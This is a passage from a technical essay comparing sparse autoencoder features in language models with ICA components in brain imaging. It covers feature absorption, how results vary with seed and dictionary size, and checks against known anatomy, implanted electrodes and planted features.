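| Active on "snake" | Both | Second only |
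| L1 cost on "snake" | 1 + 1 = 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| L1 cost on other S words | 1 | 1 |

Both pairs reconstruct every word exactly, but the absorbing pair has a lower L1 penalty on "snake" and the same penalty on every other word. The first latent therefore stops activating on "snake". The encoder can do this easily by taking the dot product of its input with the "starts with S" direction minus the "snake" direction, which gives 1 on other S words and 0 on "snake". TopK has no L1 penalty, but it also favors absorption, because absorption frees one of the k places for another latent.

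Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They first produced it with four planted features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only together with a general one, the specific feature's latent absorbed the general feature, and the general feature's latent did not activate whenever the specific feature was present. The latents for the other two features stayed correct.

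They then looked for it in Gemma-2-2B. One SAE had a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect). This latent did not activate on the word "short", though the model could spell the word. A second latent, which responded to variants of "short", activated instead. Its direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's did, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

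Chanin and colleagues tested this by ablating latents. Ablating the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter far more than ablating any other latent did. When they first removed the "starts with S" part of the latent's direction, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model used the spelling information, but the SAE had moved it to a latent that an auditor would have labelled "short".

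They found absorption in every one of the hundreds of SAEs they examined, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. They counted a case only if all the main latents were inactive and one other latent clearly replaced them, so their rates are probably too low. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, also counts partial absorption, in which the main latent stays active but more weakly. For each word, it divides the absorbing latents' contribution to the first-letter direction by the combined contribution of the absorbing and main latents. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) explains that if the main latent fails to activate on three out of ten S words and other latents fully replace it, the score is 30%.

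*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports these scores for Gemma-2-2B:

| Layer | SAE | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% ± 20 | 29% ± 13 |
| 14 | 33% ± 19 | 25% ± 18 |
| 18 | 26% ± 24 | 53% ± 20 |

In these SAEs, other latents supplied roughly a third of the first-letter information. Spelling may be an unusually hard case, because every latent for a particular word can absorb that word's first letter. An auditor therefore can't use these figures to estimate how often a "deception" latent would miss a familiar kind of deception. Absorption could still affect such a latent if one kind of deception had its own latent. As with a polysemantic neuron, the general latent's top examples would show no sign of the problem.

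Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that in a dictionary that is optimal under the L1 penalty, no latent can be active only when another is, unless the two have the same direction. So if "dog" and "labrador" have different directions, they can't both have latents that are active exactly when the concept is present. With enough spare latents, using a single latent for any features that occur together also lowers the penalty. As latents are added, the optimum eventually gives every distinct direction in the data its own latent. Nested latents can therefore be missing even when training succeeds, so their absence is no evidence that the language model lacks nested concepts.

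Dorrell checked a public SAE for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, on the text collection used to train it. None of the 14 million pairs among its 3,700 most active latents broke the rule. But some pairs did break it on French and German Wikipedia and on code. For example, one latent for French loan words was active throughout the French text, including every time a grammatical latent was active. So an auditor can't assume that latents relate in the same way on different kinds of text.

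Such proofs describe the best possible dictionary, and training may not reach it. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs with an L1 penalty on 256 planted features in 64 dimensions, varying the number of nested pairs. None recovered all the features, and none merged a nested pair into one latent as the theory predicts. Reconstruction was almost perfect, but in every setting the SAEs averaged at least 75 active latents per input, more than the 64 dimensions of the space. With so many active latents, an SAE can reconstruct its inputs well without having found the features. The clean absorption in the four-feature experiment may therefore depend on an easy setting, although the GPT-2 result suggests that some real SAEs come close to the optimum.

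Chanin and colleagues found that changing an SAE's size or sparsity reduces absorption but doesn't remove it. Making the SAE narrower also causes correlated features to mix, a problem that *Feature Hedging* (2025) examines. Matryoshka SAEs address the cause of absorption more directly. The first part of the dictionary has to reconstruct "snake" without a "snake" latent, so the general latent must stay active on it. Plascencia cites experiments by Bussmann and colleagues in which this reduced absorption of planted features. If an auditor already has labelled examples of a concept, a linear classifier trained on the activations is a simpler alternative. In the first-letter tests, it outperformed the best-matching latents of every Gemma SAE.

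## How results change with the random seed and the number of components

Two analysts can apply the same method to the same data and get different units. ICA and SAE training usually start from random numbers set by a seed, and different seeds can produce different units. The analysts may also choose different numbers of components or latents. Brain imaging researchers studied both problems for years before anyone trained an SAE on a language model.

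### Running ICA many times

Infomax and FastICA adjust their components step by step until no small change improves them. They can stop at a local optimum, which is better than nearby solutions but not the best overall. Either way, the analyst gets the requested number of components but can't tell from that run which ones would reappear in another.

In 2003, Himberg and Hyvärinen, in *Icasso*, presented software that measures this. ICASSO runs ICA many times, pools the components from every run, and calculates the absolute correlation |r| between each pair. It then merges the most similar components into clusters, and goes on merging until it reaches a number of clusters that the analyst chooses. Each cluster gets a score:

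I_q = (average |r| within the cluster) − (average |r| with components outside it)

If the components in a cluster have an average correlation of 0.95 with one another and 0.05 with the rest, the score is 0.90. A component that appears unchanged in every run and correlates with nothing else scores 1. The analyst keeps the most central member of each tight cluster, which is a safer estimate than any single run gives.

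Repeating the analysis from new random starts on the same data tests the algorithm. Bootstrapping, which draws a new dataset at random from the original samples, tests whether the result depends on a few particular samples.

Himberg and Hyvärinen tried ICASSO on a recording of the brain's magnetic field that included signals from blinks, biting and a digital watch. They ran FastICA 15 times with 20 components each and ranked the components by how consistently they recurred. Eye movements ranked first and second, the heartbeat third, biting fifth and sixth, and the watch seventh. The fourth-ranked component stayed in the top four every time they repeated the experiment, but they had no physiological explanation for it. A high score shows that a component recurs across runs, but the analyst still has to find out what it represents.

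Wei, Bao and Fan (2022), in *Comparing the reliability of different ICA algorithms for fMRI analysis*, used ICASSO to compare four algorithms that depend on the random start. One scan came from a patient receiving electrical stimulation, and the other from a healthy man who moved his foot or imagined moving it. The researchers ran ICASSO ten times per algorithm and scan, with between 10 and 100 runs of ICA each time. A reliable algorithm should put exactly one component from each run into every cluster, so they also counted the clusters that broke this rule:

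| Algorithm | Stimulation: best median score | Stimulation: irregular clusters (of 120) | Movement: best median score | Movement: irregular clusters (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infomax | 0.984 | 0 | 0.995 | 0 |
| FastICA | 0.952 | 21 | 0.990 | 6 |
| EVD | 0.967 | 2 | 0.924 | 2 |
| COMBI | 0.919 | 48 | 0.976 | 13 |

Infomax was the most repeatable algorithm, and ten runs were enough to get consistent results from it. However, the difference in scores between Infomax and FastICA was not statistically significant on either scan, and two people are too few to rank algorithms in general.

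The comparison also shows that two algorithms can each give repeatable results and still disagree with each other. On the stimulation scan, EVD scored higher than FastICA for repeatability, but its maps had a median correlation of only 0.52 with those from Infomax, compared with 0.997 for FastICA. Wei and colleagues also tested five algorithms that return identical results on every run, and their median correlations with Infomax on this scan ranged from 0.66 to 0.96. Using a method without randomness, or always using the same seed, therefore hides the uncertainty in the results without reducing it.

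A harder test is whether a component also appears in another person's brain. *Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency* (Hyvärinen and Ramkumar, 2013) runs ICA separately on each person's data and tests whether any components match more closely than expected by chance. The chance model assumes that the brains have unrelated maps and that ICA has failed, returning a random rotation of the whitened data. The method also corrects for the number of comparisons: with 12 people and 40 components each, there are 2,640 tests, so keeping the risk of any false cluster below 5% requires a p-value of about 0.00002 for the first match. Components that pass are unlikely to be accidents of one run or one scan, but they could still be artefacts that everybody produces, such as eye movements.

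### One network or four

The analyst chooses how many components ICA returns, a number called the model order, and this choice affects what counts as a unit. A well-known example is the default mode network, a set of brain regions that become less active during many tasks.

Uddin, Betzel and colleagues (2023), in *Controversies and progress on standardization of large-scale brain network nomenclature*, tracked this network across public results from the Human Connectome Project, a large collection of brain scans. When the analysis used 15 or 25 components, the network had two parts, one towards the front of the brain and one linked to the medial temporal lobe. At 50 components, the front part split into an upper and a lower part. At 100, the other part also split, making four parts. The network split further at 200 and 300.

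This makes the names unreliable. At order 15, either component could be taken for the default mode network, and a researcher might study one and discard the other. Uddin and colleagues also asked brain researchers to name networks from pictures. More than 90% gave the same name to the clearest images of the default, visual and somatomotor networks, but agreement on other widely distributed networks was much lower.

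One explanation for the splitting is overfitting. With too many components, ICA can fit noise with the spare ones, which produces maps with a single tiny, intense spot. Earlier studies advised against using more than about 70 components because the results became unstable. If the extra components are noise, an analyst should use a small number of components and ignore the finer divisions.

The other explanation is that the brain has a real hierarchy, with smaller networks inside larger ones, and each model order shows one level. Wylie, Kronberg and colleagues (2021) compared the two explanations in *Stable Meta-Networks, Noise, and Artifacts in the Human Connectome*, using scans of 1,084 people. They ran ICA at every order from 2 to 10 and then in steps of 10 up to 300, with 50 bootstrap samples at each order.

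Overfitting was a minor problem. Components with spots characteristic of overfitting appeared at high orders, but they were a small minority and easy to identify automatically. The median ICASSO score stayed above 0.95 at every order, and the mean stayed above 0.9 up to order 270. But some components were unstable at orders as low as 30, where the worst scored 0.66.

Wylie and colleagues suspected that many unstable components were networks about to split. Near the order where a network splits, some bootstrap samples return the whole network and others return its parts, which lowers the score even if both versions are real. When the researchers averaged each component's score with those of its closest matches at neighbouring orders, the lowest scores rose. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because averaging tends to raise the lowest scores whatever the cause, and some scores stayed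 low.

The components also didn't form a clean hierarchy. At order 2, one component covered visual and attention regions, and the other covered control regions and parts of the default mode network. This split broadly matches the top level of hierarchies that other methods find. But the somatomotor network was missing at orders 2 and 3, then appeared complete at order 4 without splitting off from anything. At order 7, a control network covered both sides of the brain. Only its right half remained at order 8, and the left half reappeared at order 9.

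With fewer components than sources, ICA has to merge some sources and drop others. To check that the somatomotor network had been in the data, Wylie and colleagues ran ICA at order 2, subtracted the most stable component from the scans, and repeated the process. After three rounds, a component much like the missing network appeared. So failing to find a network at one order is poor evidence that the brain lacks it. The same caution applies to an auditor who finds no latent for a behaviour in one SAE.

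High stability at order 300 is evidence against noise, but it does not establish a hierarchy. Many properties of the cortex vary gradually, and an algorithm could divide a smooth gradient at the same place every time. Evidence from outside ICA is more useful. Uddin and colleagues cite task experiments in which the two main parts of the default mode network were involved in different mental processes.

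Ray, McKay and colleagues (2013), in *ICA model order selection of task co-activation networks*, used outside evidence to choose the number of components, or order. They applied ICA to the locations of brain activity reported in 8,637 experiments, each labelled with its task and the mental processes involved. At each of 19 orders from 20 to 200, they grouped the labels by their associated components and measured how well the resulting tree fitted the data. Orders 20 and 70 fitted best, with scores of 0.51 and 0.52, and orders 50 and 190 fitted worst. Scores ranged only from 0.44 to 0.52, so the case for these two best orders is modest. Ray and colleagues recommend 20 for large networks and 70 for the parts of those networks.

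Researchers now commonly address this problem by reporting results for several numbers of components. The Human Connectome Project publishes six decompositions, with between 15 and 300 components. Wylie and colleagues consider 20 components a good choice, but only one of many possible scales, and they consider no number inherently better than the others.

### SAEs trained from different seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP output in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared between seeds.

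This figure depends on what counts as shared. Latents have no fixed order, so latent 7 in one SAE may correspond to latent 20,000 in another. Paulo and Belrose paired latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They did this once using the decoder directions and once using the encoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings matched the same two latents, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

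The rule is strict but reasonable. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space almost always have a similarity below 0.15, so a score of 0.7 is far above chance. The similarities also formed two separate groups, one high and one low, so the exact threshold matters less. Matching each latent to its nearest neighbour, without requiring one-to-one pairs, gave almost the same fraction.

For Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each shared 42% of their features. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs. About 35% of the latents in an average SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that some would still have none however many more SAEs were trained.

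Many of the unshared latents had poor explanations, but some had very good ones. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given only a written description of this latent could tell with 87% accuracy which texts activated it, where guessing would give 50%. The closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and a vague description, so an auditor using that SAE would have missed a clear pattern because of the seed. The rarest latents were the least likely to have counterparts, which matters if the behaviour under investigation is rare.

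The fraction of shared features also depended on how Paulo and Belrose trained the SAEs:

| Change | Effect on shared features |
|---|---|
| More latents | Fewer |
| More active latents per token | Fewer |
| Longer training | More |
| ReLU or Gated SAE with an L1 penalty, instead of TopK | More |

A Gated SAE determines whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is. ReLU SAEs kept their advantage over TopK SAEs at similar sparsity. Paulo and Belrose suggest that the abrupt cut-off in TopK adds local optima to a training problem that already has many. Absorption is probably not the main cause, because it is worse in sparser SAEs, whereas these SAEs agreed less when more latents were active.

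Size and design help explain why earlier studies looked more encouraging. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that 94% of latents had a close counterpart in another SAE of the same size. They used ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 Small, matched latents by decoder direction alone, and did not require one-to-one pairs.

Balagansky and colleagues successfully matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 using the Gemma Scope SAEs, but the match probably depended on every SAE in the collection having started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose later learned of the shared seed from the DeepMind team.

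In ICASSO's terms, Paulo and Belrose tested only the effect of random starts. Two auditors would probably also train on different text, so their SAEs might agree even less. A direct comparison with the brain-scan numbers would be unfair to SAEs, because 300 components is far fewer than 131,000 latents and an ICASSO score is not a fraction of shared units. But the typical ICA component stayed stable as the number of components rose, whereas larger SAEs agreed less.

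### Adding and swapping latents

Changing an SAE's size has much the same effect as changing ICA's model order. A latent in a small SAE can split into several more specific ones in a larger SAE, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three latents in a larger SAE, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

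If splitting were the only change, SAEs of different sizes would represent the same information at different levels of detail. Leask and colleagues tested this with SAE stitching, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. They trained eight SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents each.

Leask and colleagues called a latent in the larger SAE novel if its decoder direction had a similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the smaller SAE. Adding a novel latent to the smaller SAE usually reduced its reconstruction error, which means the latent supplied missing information. Adding any other latent usually increased the error, because the SAE then represented the same information twice. They therefore swapped these other latents in groups, removing the similar latents from the smaller SAE as they added the ones from the larger SAE. By adding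 the novel latents and then swapping the rest, they could turn the smaller SAE into the larger one step by step.

Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 were novel relative to the SAE with 768 latents. Adding them all to the smaller SAE cut its squared error by almost 10%, about half of the difference in error between the two SAEs. One novel latent responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. So the smaller SAE was leaving information out, much as ICA at order 2 left out the somatomotor network.

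Leask and colleagues chose the method's similarity threshold by looking at the results, and for two Gemma Scope SAEs they had to lower it from 0.7 to 0.4. The exact count of novel latents is therefore somewhat arbitrary, but the drop in error is direct evidence that larger SAEs capture information that smaller ones miss.

### Taking "Einstein" apart

Larger SAEs can also merge features that a smaller one keeps separate. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and shape, and two of them are active on a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine latents, one for each combination, and only one is active. The sparsity rule favours the second solution, although a "blue square" latent gives no more information than "blue" and "square" together.

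Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. They trained it to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 SAE from a dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents, using about four at a time.

The direction for "Einstein" broke into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To test whether such decompositions make sense, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 sampled latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

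The meta-latents were also similar to the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. The meta-SAE's reconstructions were only slightly worse after its directions were replaced with the nearest ones from an ordinary SAE of similar size and its encoder was retrained. Leask and colleagues conclude that many latents in large SAEs are combinations of latents from smaller ones.

This is good evidence that the "Einstein" latent is not an indivisible unit, but the parts don't fully account for it. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and some of the rest could be specific to Einstein. Related features might also have similar directions even if the model doesn't build one from the others. The parts are simpler, but that doesn't make them more fundamental, because they come from another SAE whose size researchers had to choose.

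Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and indivisible. In their results, small SAEs are incomplete and large ones contain latents that can be divided. The researchers are unsure whether canonical units exist.

### Replies to the instability results

One reply is that comparing individual latents may be the wrong test, because unstable latents may still span reproducible subspaces (Gerasimov et al., 2026). Suppose one SAE learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). No pair across the two SAEs has a similarity above 0.67, so they share no latents under Paulo and Belrose's rule, even though both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

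If this is common, two auditors could agree on which subspace matters for a behaviour and get the same result when they ablate all of it, but they could not rely on labels for the individual latents.

Researchers can also change the training to make SAEs more consistent. Luke Marks and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs from two seeds together and pushed them to align. Nelson and colleagues and Wang and colleagues had the same aim with their modified and ordered SAEs, but results on real language models were mixed. However, when SAEs are trained to agree, their agreement is weaker evidence about the language model than if they had reached the same latents independently.

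A third reply is that a set of units can be useful without being unique, just as brain researchers use 20 components for some purposes and 70 for others. Leask and colleagues recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. When they tested how well a single latent could identify known properties, such as the sentiment of a review, the best size depended on the property. Paulo and Belrose likewise regard an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up activation space, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

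An auditor with labelled examples can use them to find which SAE performs best. An auditor searching for an unknown behaviour has no such examples and can't tell which size or seed would reveal it. Training several SAEs and examining the latents from all of them would reduce the risk of missing it, but would take more compute and time. Keeping only the latents that recur, as ICASSO does with components, would give more repeatable results but would discard clear latents like the one for court citations.

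### Neurons and the model's own seed

Neurons avoid most of these problems because they don't depend on the auditor's choices or random seed, though they do depend on the seed the developer used to train the model.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from five different seeds by correlating the activations of every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had counterparts in the other models that were consistently active on the same inputs. The neurons with counterparts usually had clear meanings.

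If a developer retrains a model from a new seed, an auditor can't expect most neuron labels to carry over. The labels can still be right for the original model, and an audit usually concerns one particular model. An unstable SAE is a more immediate problem, because two auditors can get different latents from the same model.

Learned features may have an advantage when the model itself changes. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on two one-layer transformers initialized from different seeds and found that the latents were mostly similar. But those SAEs were small and used an L1 penalty, conditions under which Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement. The result may therefore not hold for the much larger SAEs that auditors use on current models.

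## Checking brain components against known anatomy and implanted electrodes

A component that appears in every run of ICA may still not correspond to any source in the brain. To check, researchers need evidence that the algorithm didn't use. For EEG, they have the physics of how brain tissue produces voltages at the scalp and recordings from electrodes implanted in the brain.

### Components that look like one patch of cortex

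Scalp electrodes pick up brain activity only when many neighbouring nerve cells are active in synchrony, because unsynchronised signals mostly cancel out. Connections in the cortex are far denser over very short distances than over long ones, so cells are most likely to synchronise within a small patch. At the scalp, the field of such a patch is almost the same as that of a single dipole, a tiny current source with a position and a direction. A component that represents one patch should therefore have a scalp map that a single dipole can reproduce.

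Delorme, Palmer and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Independent EEG Sources Are Dipolar*. They ran 22 algorithms on 71-channel recordings from 13 people doing a memory task, with about 300,000 time points per person. For each component, they searched for the dipole that best fitted its scalp map, and called the component near-dipolar if that dipole left less than 10% of the map's variance unexplained.

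They also measured how much mutual information each algorithm removed, meaning how much more independent the components were than the original channels. Nobody can feasibly calculate the total mutual information among 71 channels, but the reduction is easy to calculate, because the joint entropy of the channels cancels out:

information removed = (sum of channel entropies) − (sum of component entropies) + log |det W|

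Here W is the unmixing matrix, and each entropy involves only one signal at a time.

| Method | Information removed (kbit/s) | Near-dipolar components |
|---|---|---|
| AMICA | 43.12 | 48.6% |
| Infomax | 43.07 | 41.6% |
| FastICA | 42.71 | 35.5% |
| SOBI | 42.51 | 24.5% |
| Sphering | 42.34 | 87.0% |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 41.86 | 4.4% |
| ERICA | 38.78 | 39.7% |

AMICA is an ICA algorithm that learns the distribution of each component from the data, whereas Infomax assumes one in advance. SOBI looks for signals that are uncorrelated at many time delays. AMICA removed the most information, and about 34 of its 71 components were near-dipolar. PCA removed only 3% less information but returned about three near-dipolar components. Across 18 of the methods, the two measures were almost linearly related, with an r² of 0.96 when the researchers used a stricter limit of 5% unexplained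 variance.

This agreement counts as evidence because mutual information depends only on the components' time courses, and the dipole fit depends only on their scalp maps. The algorithms did not use the electrode positions, so they couldn't have optimized for physically plausible maps. If the components were just convenient summaries of the data, there would be no obvious reason for more independent time courses to come with more plausible maps.

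The straight-line fit depends on which algorithms are included, though. Delorme and colleagues left out ERICA and two other algorithms because they removed less information than sphering, but kept six methods, including PCA, that also removed less than sphering. Using the published averages for the 10% limit, r² is about 0.93 for the 18 methods and about 0.02 if the three excluded algorithms are added. Those three may have failed on this kind of data, since the researchers ran them with default settings. In that case, the relationship holds among algorithms that work reasonably well, which is still a useful result.

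Delorme and colleagues also chose their participants from a larger group of 23, based partly on how good the ICA results looked. The 48.6% figure may therefore be too high for a typical recording.

### Why sphering scores 87%

Sphering had by far the highest share of near-dipolar components, although it doesn't separate sources. It is the whitening step that usually comes before ICA, in a form that keeps each component centred on one electrode. Each component's scalp map peaks at its electrode and fades around it, much like the map of an outward-pointing dipole directly below that electrode. Sphering's components therefore pass the test whatever the brain is doing, and the dipoles fitted to them reflect the positions of the electrodes.

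PCA's low score also follows from its construction. Its scalp maps must be at right angles to one another, which forces most of them into checkerboard patterns that no single dipole can match. The contrast between AMICA and PCA, the most striking among the ordinary methods, is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The differences among the ICA algorithms are more informative because their design guarantees neither a high nor a low score.

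Even those differences need careful interpretation, because most ICA algorithms start from sphered data. They begin with a high share of near-dipolar maps and lose some as they make the time courses more independent, so an algorithm that stopped too early could look good on the dipole test alone. Measuring mutual information guards against this mistake, since stopping early would leave more information shared between the time courses.

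As a random baseline, the researchers also fitted dipoles to the raw scalp maps at 71 randomly chosen moments in each recording, and found far fewer good fits than among the ICA components. But sphering also produces more good fits than this baseline, so comparing a method with random data isn't enough to show that it finds sources. Researchers also need to try the test on a method that produces orderly results but is known not to find sources.

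A near-dipolar map doesn't show that a component comes from the brain, because eye movements, scalp muscles and a loose electrode can all produce one. A real source can also have a map that isn't near-dipolar if it involves two places at once, such as both eyes during a blink or two strongly connected patches of cortex.

### Recording from the scalp and inside the brain at once

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy to find out where their seizures start. If researchers record scalp EEG at the same time, they can compare ICA components with signals from inside the brain.

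Barborica, Mindruta and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting seizure onset from surface EEG with independent component analysis*, checked components of scalp EEG against implanted electrodes in 14 patients, but could analyse only eight. Of the other six, four had no seizure during the recording, one had a scalp recording spoiled by muscle signals, and one had seizures that did not start in a single area. Each of the eight had 21 to 37 electrodes on the scalp and 124 to 214 contacts inside the brain.

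For each patient, the researchers took 30 seconds of scalp EEG around the start of a seizure and ran Infomax on it. They kept the components that a dipole explained well, and an epilepsy specialist picked the one that best captured the seizure. They then calculated the coherence between that component and the signal from each pair of implanted contacts. Coherence measures how consistently two signals vary together at a given frequency.

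The chosen component had high coherence with the area where the seizure began in only two of the eight patients, and in both this area was near the surface of the brain. In one patient, ICA isolated a rhythm of about 60 cycles per second that was barely visible in the scalp recording, and the component's dipole was 4.4 mm from the nearest contact in the seizure area. In the other, the component was most coherent with a pair of contacts in the correct area, but its dipole was 38.6 mm from them. ICA can therefore recover a source's time course even when the scalp map gives the wrong location.

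The other six patients had deeper seizure areas, and coherence was low. Across all eight patients, the dipole was on average 47 mm from the centre of the seizure area, often far enough to be in a different lobe. Two other ways of locating the source from the same components had average errors of 50 and 55 mm. One of the six patients had a slow rhythm and a fast one at the same pair of contacts, and ICA captured only the slow one. Fast activity at the start of a seizure often involves a small area of cortex, so it may be too weak to reach the scalp, and no unmixing method can recover a signal that the scalp electrodes don't record.

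The researchers could also estimate how much of the error came from their equipment, because passing a current through an implanted contact creates a source at a known position. In preliminary tests with 135 such stimulations in six patients, the average error was 19 mm. So the small number of scalp electrodes and the approximate head model probably explain only part of the 47 mm error.

In both successful cases, the researchers used the implanted electrodes to find when the seizure began, and a specialist then chose the component. The study shows that ICA can isolate a seizure source from scalp EEG, but it doesn't measure how often an analyst with only the scalp recording would recognise that source.

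ICA has detected some deep sources in magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings, at least for the brief epileptic spikes that occur between seizures. Pizzo, Roehri and colleagues (2019, *Deep brain activities can be detected with magnetoencephalography*) looked for components that matched the hippocampus, the amygdala or nearby tissue in 14 patients. They found them in eight patients when they used the implanted electrodes to select the moments of the spikes, and in six when they ran ICA on the continuous recording. Only five of the 115 components they examined stood out from the rest of the MEG signal at the moment of the spikes, so ICA had separated signals that stronger activity masked.

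Coelli, Medina Villalon and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of beamformer and ICA for dynamic connectivity analysis*, compared ICA with a beamformer, a method that estimates the activity at a chosen location in the brain. At least one of the two methods matched the implanted electrodes well in six of eight patients, and ICA was the better match in four of those six. In simulations with two sources, ICA had more trouble when the sources' time courses were correlated, and the beamformer had more trouble when the sources produced similar patterns at the sensors. ICA's weakness is expected because it assumes that sources are independent, and it matters in epilepsy because activity often spreads from one region to another.

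ICA isn't the only method that misses deep sources. *Assessing Strengths and Limitations of Magnetoencephalography Source Imaging With Intracerebral EEG* describes a patient in whom another method placed a deep spike 28 mm from its peak, although the method had been very accurate for two patients with spikes near the surface.

Implanted electrodes are also an imperfect standard. They cover only a small part of the brain, so a seizure may start where there is no contact, and each contact can record a mixture of signals. In *Identification of Early Hippocampal Dynamics during Recognition Memory with Independent Component Analysis*, López-Madrona, Trébuchon and colleagues (2024) ran ICA on the implanted recordings of ten patients who were trying to recognise pictures. ICA separated two signals in the hippocampus, which peaked about 250 and 400 milliseconds after a picture appeared. The researchers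 couldn't identify the earlier signal directly in the raw recordings. A scalp component could therefore match a real source and still correlate poorly with every contact.

### Removing blinks and muscle signals

Most EEG researchers use ICA more modestly, to clean their recordings. They identify the components that represent blinks or muscle activity, set these to zero, and mix the remaining components back together with the matrix A. As with fMRI, this requires only that the artefact components contain no brain signal.

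Blinks suit the method well because they are large, frequent and always come from the same place. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Key Takeaways and References* recommends removing only the few components that match well-understood artefacts, and only if those artefacts are causing a problem. *Frontocingulate-parietal-limbic circuits associated with both ruminative brooding and self-regulatory processes*, a 2026 study, reports removing more, an average of 4.7 of 20 components per participant.

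Bailey, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *EEG is better when cleaning effectively targets artifacts*, tested whether this cleaning also removes brain signal. Their main data came from 63 people who responded to some stimuli ("go") and held back on others ("no-go"). The researchers removed the eye components in the usual way, then examined only trials without blinks or eye movements, where cleaning should have changed nothing.

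At an electrode on the forehead, subtracting the eye components raised the effect size of the difference between the brain's responses to go and no-go stimuli from 0.63 to 1.05. The difference grew because the eye components contained part of the brain's response, mainly on no-go trials, so subtracting them shifted the no-go average and left the go average almost unchanged.

In this case, losing brain signal made the finding look stronger. Researchers often judge a cleaning method by whether it increases the difference between two conditions known to differ. A method can pass that test by distorting the data, much as sphering passes the dipole test without finding sources.

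Muscle components contained brain responses too. To recognise muscle activity, Bailey and colleagues relied on an earlier experiment in which a drug paralysed volunteers' scalp muscles. Muscle activity adds high frequencies to a recording, and the experiment showed how strong high frequencies can be, relative to low ones, without it. This is a better reference than most tests of ICA have, because the drug removes the artefact at its source.

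Bailey and colleagues propose removing less. Their method cleans eye components only around blinks and eye movements, and removes only frequencies above 15 Hz from muscle components. To test it, they divided the size of the signal during blinks by its size just before and after. A ratio of 1 would mean no trace of the blink remained. Raw data commonly have a ratio above 3. Ordinary subtraction reduced it to 1.15 and the new method to 1.04, partly because the new method preserved more of the signal between blinks. They were testing their own software, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

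In a newsletter for users of the widely used EEGLAB software, Arnaud Delorme and Scott Makeig defend cleaning with ICA. They accept that eye components may include a relatively small amount of brain activity when a recording has few channels, such as 19. But Bailey's go/no-go recordings had 64 channels, so the problem isn't limited to recordings with few channels.

Removing artefacts also doesn't reliably improve neural networks that classify EEG. Kang, Chen and Wallraven (2024), in *I see artifacts*, found that removing them with ICA did not improve accuracy on three tasks. Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025), in *The More, the Better?*, trained 4,800 models and got the worst results from raw data, but simple processing without artefact removal tended to work better than more elaborate cleaning. These results don't show that cleaning damages the brain signal, because a network can use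 eye movements to classify trials if people move their eyes differently in each condition. Removing those movements would then lower its accuracy even if the cleaning left the brain signal intact.

An auditor who ablates a latent in a language model faces a similar problem. If the latent for one feature also carries part of another, ablating it removes both, and either loss could explain a change in the model's behaviour. The auditor can apply Bailey's check by ablating the latent on inputs where its supposed feature is absent. If the model's output still changes, the latent carries something else.

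## Checking learned features against planted features and random baselines

Brain researchers can compare an ICA component with the signal from an implanted electrode. Researchers who study language models can record every neuron, but they have no independent record of the features a model represents. Some therefore build artificial activations from known features and check whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds them. Others run the usual quality tests on SAEs or language models with random parts. If these score as well as trained ones, a good score is no evidence that an SAE has found the model's features. Sphering showed that brain research needs this precaution too.

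### 3,200 planted features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of them, with strengths close to 1. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on these sums, giving each the correct number of latents, 3,200, and the correct average number of active latents, 20.

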